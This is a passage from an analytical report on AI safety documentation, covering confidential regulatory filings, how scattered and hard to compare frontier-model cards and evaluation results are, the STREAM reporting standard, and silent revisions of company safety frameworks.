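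That may change. In November a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory independent audits, with the option of having officials assign the auditors. The panel also wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has also asked for a stronger law. It changed its position in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

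### Is confidentiality worth the cost?

There are good reasons to keep some filings secret. An unredacted Model Report describes a company's defenses against theft and the known limits of its safeguards, which would help anyone planning an attack. Anthropic left its most likely attack scenarios out of its public safeguards report for this reason. Confidentiality could also make companies more candid, because a company that expects its rivals and critics to read a filing will be careful about what it admits and won't want to describe its plans for the next six months.

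One outside evaluation gives this argument some support. METR's private questions about Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to discover that it had been wrong about its own training. Anthropic might never have looked into the question if METR had only had the published report.

The dispute in California is limited evidence on the other side. The state says that OpenAI told it little even under subpoena. However, a company under investigation has reasons to say as little as possible, and they don't apply to a routine filing with an emergency office. The routine filings may be much franker, but the public can't judge because they are confidential.

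A more basic objection is that regulators don't have to publish their findings, as METR did. Readers of METR's review learned where it disagreed with Anthropic and which claims it couldn't check. If the AI Office finds the same sort of flaw in a Model Report, it can ask the company to fix it without telling the public. Customers, researchers and voters would then have to trust the company's tests and the regulator's reading of them, with no way to assess either or to know whether the regulator had read the report at all.

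Companies could solve most of this problem by publishing details that would not help attackers: the date they filed a report, the model version it covers, the names of the outside evaluators, and whether they used the 15-day extension or the "similarly safe" exemption. Readers could then see whether a model had reached the market before officials had its full test results. Neither the EU's code nor SB 53 requires companies to publish all of these details. British lawmakers asked Google for some of them in an August 2025 letter, but Google could still decline to provide them.

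## How usable scattered safety information is

By the end of 2025, a reader who wanted to know how dangerous a model was might need its model card, an addendum, the company's framework, a risk report and several outside papers. All of these were public, but they helped only people who could find and understand them.

Suppose that in December 2025 someone wanted to know how a company had judged the biological risk of a model they used. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are good test cases because both had been out for several months, which gave their developers plenty of time to publish.

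### Looking up one risk for two models

Anthropic documented Opus 4.1 in an addendum that refers readers to the May Opus 4 card for the methods and the threats Anthropic had in mind. The reader therefore needs at least four documents.

| Document | Date | What it adds on biological risk | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addendum for Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | New scores on automated tests | Any new trial with people |
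| Card for Opus 4 | May 2025, corrected in September | Methods, thresholds and a trial with people | Some thresholds and scores; what government institutes found |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | May 2025 | Definitions of the safety levels | Which test scores put a model at each level |
| Report on level 3 safeguards | May 2025 | How Anthropic blocks help with weapons | How often the filters block harmless requests |

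These sources show that Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards and did not consider Opus 4.1 "notably more capable". How much Opus 4.1 would help someone plan an attack remains unknown. Opus 4 came close to Anthropic's limit in the trial with human participants, so a slightly better model might have exceeded it. This missing information matters less because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 with level 3 safeguards anyway.

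Safety information about Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, is easier to look up because Anthropic wrote a full card for it. Anthropic kept the model at level 3, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

Gemini 2.5 Pro takes a different kind of work.

| Document | Date | What it adds on biological risk | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, first version | 16 April 2025 | Nothing | All results |
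| Model card, updated | 9 May 2025 | Google's conclusion; scores on six multiple-choice tests next to older Gemini models | Scores from experts' open-ended questions; how human experts do on the tests |
| Model card, later version | 27 June 2025 | The same comparison with older Gemini models | Still no human scores |
| Three papers about the tests, by other organizations | 2024 and 2025 | Human experts' scores | Anything about Google's conclusion |

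Google's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat outperformed its predecessors. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human scores to the comparison. Gemini beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version, which favors Gemini. Google had concluded that the model didn't consistently help with the hardest steps of making a weapon. That may be right, but Google didn't explain why expert-level scores don't count against that conclusion.

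The human scores counted as moved elsewhere under the replacement test, and most were public before Google published its results, but they were of little use to anyone who didn't know which papers to look for. Even specialists could make mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Google with human comparisons on these tests, but Reed and colleagues checked each test and found none.

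### Finding the documents

AI developers have no standard place or name for safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, and information about evaluation under 52. The sample covers many kinds of model, so these figures describe the field in general better than they describe the largest companies.

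Mamirov and colleagues also had AI agents search the web for documentation on 50 models and vote on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it often. The results look doubtful, though. xAI and Meta both scored about 80% in the *Atlas*, but only 14 and 31 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index the same year. Part of the difference is because the index used harder questions and the *Atlas* covered a newer Grok model. The *Atlas* also describes a checklist of 23 items but prints one with 36. Checking whether a topic is covered is easy to automate, but it isn't a good measure of whether the coverage is useful.

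*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, recommends linking the report wherever people get the model. That would be the Hugging Face page for a downloadable model, and the developer's documentation and dashboard for a model accessed through an API.

Google DeepMind lists every version of its safety framework, with dates, on its *Frontier Safety* page. It also explains there that full test results are in its safety reports and summaries are in its model cards. A reader who starts on that page can find both for Gemini 3 Pro.

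### Comparing models

Someone choosing between models needs scores that are comparable across documents. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. But Reed and colleagues found that Google reported margins of error without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without margins of error.

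The version of the test mattered even more. OpenAI had o3 pick one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The version OpenAI used was probably too easy to show this improvement, so a reader of the o3 card would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

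Developers also count attempts differently. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI gave o3 12 tries at each hacking challenge and counted one success as a pass. It often allowed one try on AI research tasks, and it took the consensus of 32 answers on biology questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested versions of their models without safeguards. The institute found no mention of such testing from Google or Meta, so a low score from either could partly reflect refusals.

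In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and test, developers reported none of these settings and outsiders reported 16.6% of them.

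Results are also hard to check against each other, because 98.2% of model-test pairings had results from only one party. Among the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organization, about half differed by more than 5%. Most of this data concerns general ability, and developers were much less often the only source of safety test results. Reuel and colleagues also collected many of the results from leaderboards and databases, so they may have missed settings that a developer mentions only in the text of a card.

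By 2026 the amount of text had become an obstacle. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take more than 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They found that companies often ran different tests, and that even shared tests could differ in their tools, settings or choice of tasks. Some models also had little published information to compare. In their view, Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

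Free Systems' *Model Cards* site summarizes 28 models on trading cards. The cards are much easier to read, but a summary can easily leave out the conditions of a test. For example, the site lists GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, as 99.9. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that figure with a setup that included features designed by OpenAI. With the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%.

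Many readers will rely on someone else's comparison. In late 2025, the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* judged that Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general benchmarks but trailed other leading models on safety. This short summary is useful, but the newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

### From test to conclusion

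Even a reader with the right document may not be able to follow its reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the rating project AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (9 June 2025) that companies published strong scores and then declared their models safe enough without connecting the two.

His example from OpenAI was o3. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, which would have put them over its High threshold. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

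He objected to Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released without level 3 safeguards. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones had determined its decision. He called two of the thresholds "absurd". One required a fivefold improvement in the trial with people, but the group without Claude averaged 25%, so reaching it would have taken a score of 125%.

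One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that tests overstate how useful models are in real life, where people need them to remember and learn over long periods. The commenter couldn't see why, on that view, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

Stein-Perlman also thought that companies underestimated their models' abilities because they didn't try hard enough to elicit them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks, but METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks, though Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. He also explained why Google's May card showed Gemini 2.5 Pro doing badly on AI research in the text but well in the summary table. Google had first scored the model on one attempt per task and then recalculated with several, which raised the result from about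 0.15 to about 0.72. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the model depending on which it was.

He asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and he thought this should be easy to do. His criticism applies least to Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic didn't claim its tests showed the model was safe.

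Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) addressed complaints like these with a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. After consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, they set 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would suggest it is present or absent, and a sample question |
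| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers got the model to do its best |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, margins of error and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How people did and who they were, or why no human comparison was possible |
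| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it |

A company earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. It can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless experiment. The first version also leaves out red teaming and trials with people, so Anthropic's trial, probably the most informative biological test of the spring, would get no credit.

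When Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found large gaps. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria on every test. None of the reports included sample questions, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, which Stein-Perlman had asked for. Between them, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the researchers' summary, so each could improve a good deal by copying the others.

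All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. The researchers did send their assessments to the companies for comment. Although they had documented gaps in the reports, their overall impression was that model reporting had become more detailed over time.

Meta later published a report that is easier to follow than anything it released for Llama 4. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), Meta said that its 2026 model Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied. It then argued that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Because Meta presented these judgments separately, readers can question each one on its own.

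### Documents that change

Readers who cite a safety document need its text to stay the same over time. Anthropic handles changes to its system cards fairly well. It corrected the Opus 4.5 card on launch day and again the next day, and listed the changes with their dates at the front.

These lists can reveal substantive changes as well as corrected typing errors. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", explaining that this was the original wording. Few readers would have noticed the change without the list. The added word could matter because OpenAI had justified publishing no card for GPT-4.1 by saying it wasn't a frontier model.

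Safety frameworks are a bigger concern because people judge the cards against the promises in them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, looking for changes in what a company had promised to do. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change.

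Eight of the pairs came with an account, and these contained 392 important changes. By his strict standard, 64% of the changes were "silent", meaning that the reader couldn't tell what had changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which accepts a vague reference to the type of commitment, 30% were silent. The table gives his figures for four developers.

| Revision | Important changes | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
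|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first framework to version 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 34 | 17 | No account | No account |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |

By the strict standard, companies did not disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of what would cross one of its thresholds. In September 2025 it deleted that number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI weakened a commitment to give governments and outside researchers access and did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes.

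Zhu also looked for commitments that had moved to another document. He found eight in the revisions that came with an account of the changes, and the companies had not clearly announced six of these moves. Someone reading only the new framework might think the company had dropped the commitment.

Zhu acknowledges a serious weakness in the measurements. He wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and the other coders were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they were partly judging their own developer's policy. The coders agreed well on which changes were important but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which makes the strict figure less certain than the lenient one. Zhu also cautions that a company's silence about a change doesn't prove it meant to hide anything.

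New laws only partly address the problem. California requires large developers to publish a changed framework and a justification for the change within 30 days, and the EU's code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general explanation. Zhu wants developers to list each important change and its direction, or publish a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

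Announcements can also change after publication. Google's September 2025 post about version 3.0 of its framework now contains a section on version 3.1, from April 2026, so old links to the post lead to text about both versions.

### The case for several documents

Companies have good reasons to split safety information across several documents. They can give specialists the detail they need without overwhelming other readers, and they can publish new findings without waiting for their next model. Samadi argues that a set of documents isn't inherently weaker than one long report, and may be clearer if readers have a stable way to navigate it.

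Google's documentation of Gemini 3 Pro supports the first argument. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is a short summary, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the definitions and reasoning behind Google's conclusion that the model had not reached any critical level. A business that wants to know what the model is for can read only the card. Samadi worries that the card is the document that circulates, so many readers will see the conclusion without the evidence.

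Anthropic's report on its level 3 safeguards is another example. Little of its material on preventing model theft would interest someone checking test scores, and including it would have made an already long system card longer.

The Opus 4.1 addendum is more mixed. Anthropic avoided repeating dozens of pages of methods, but left the reader to work out which of the May results still applied to the newer model. Google could have included the missing human scores by adding one set of bars to an existing chart. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to prevent these problems. They give a developer no credit for a fact that appears only in another document, because they want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that nothing important "slips through the cracks".

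The argument about updates is weaker, because a company can edit the card and list the changes, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5. Separate documents weren't always published quickly, either. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4 came out more than five months after the model.

Splitting safety information across documents works best when the short document contains the conclusion, the main scores and something to compare them with, and links to the rest. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a three-page template for roughly this purpose, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Developers may still not use it. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms evaluators fill in by hand have rarely caught on, so they built a system that pulls the information from existing sources. But no such system can recover what a developer never wrote down, such as the score that would have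 changed the developer's conclusion.
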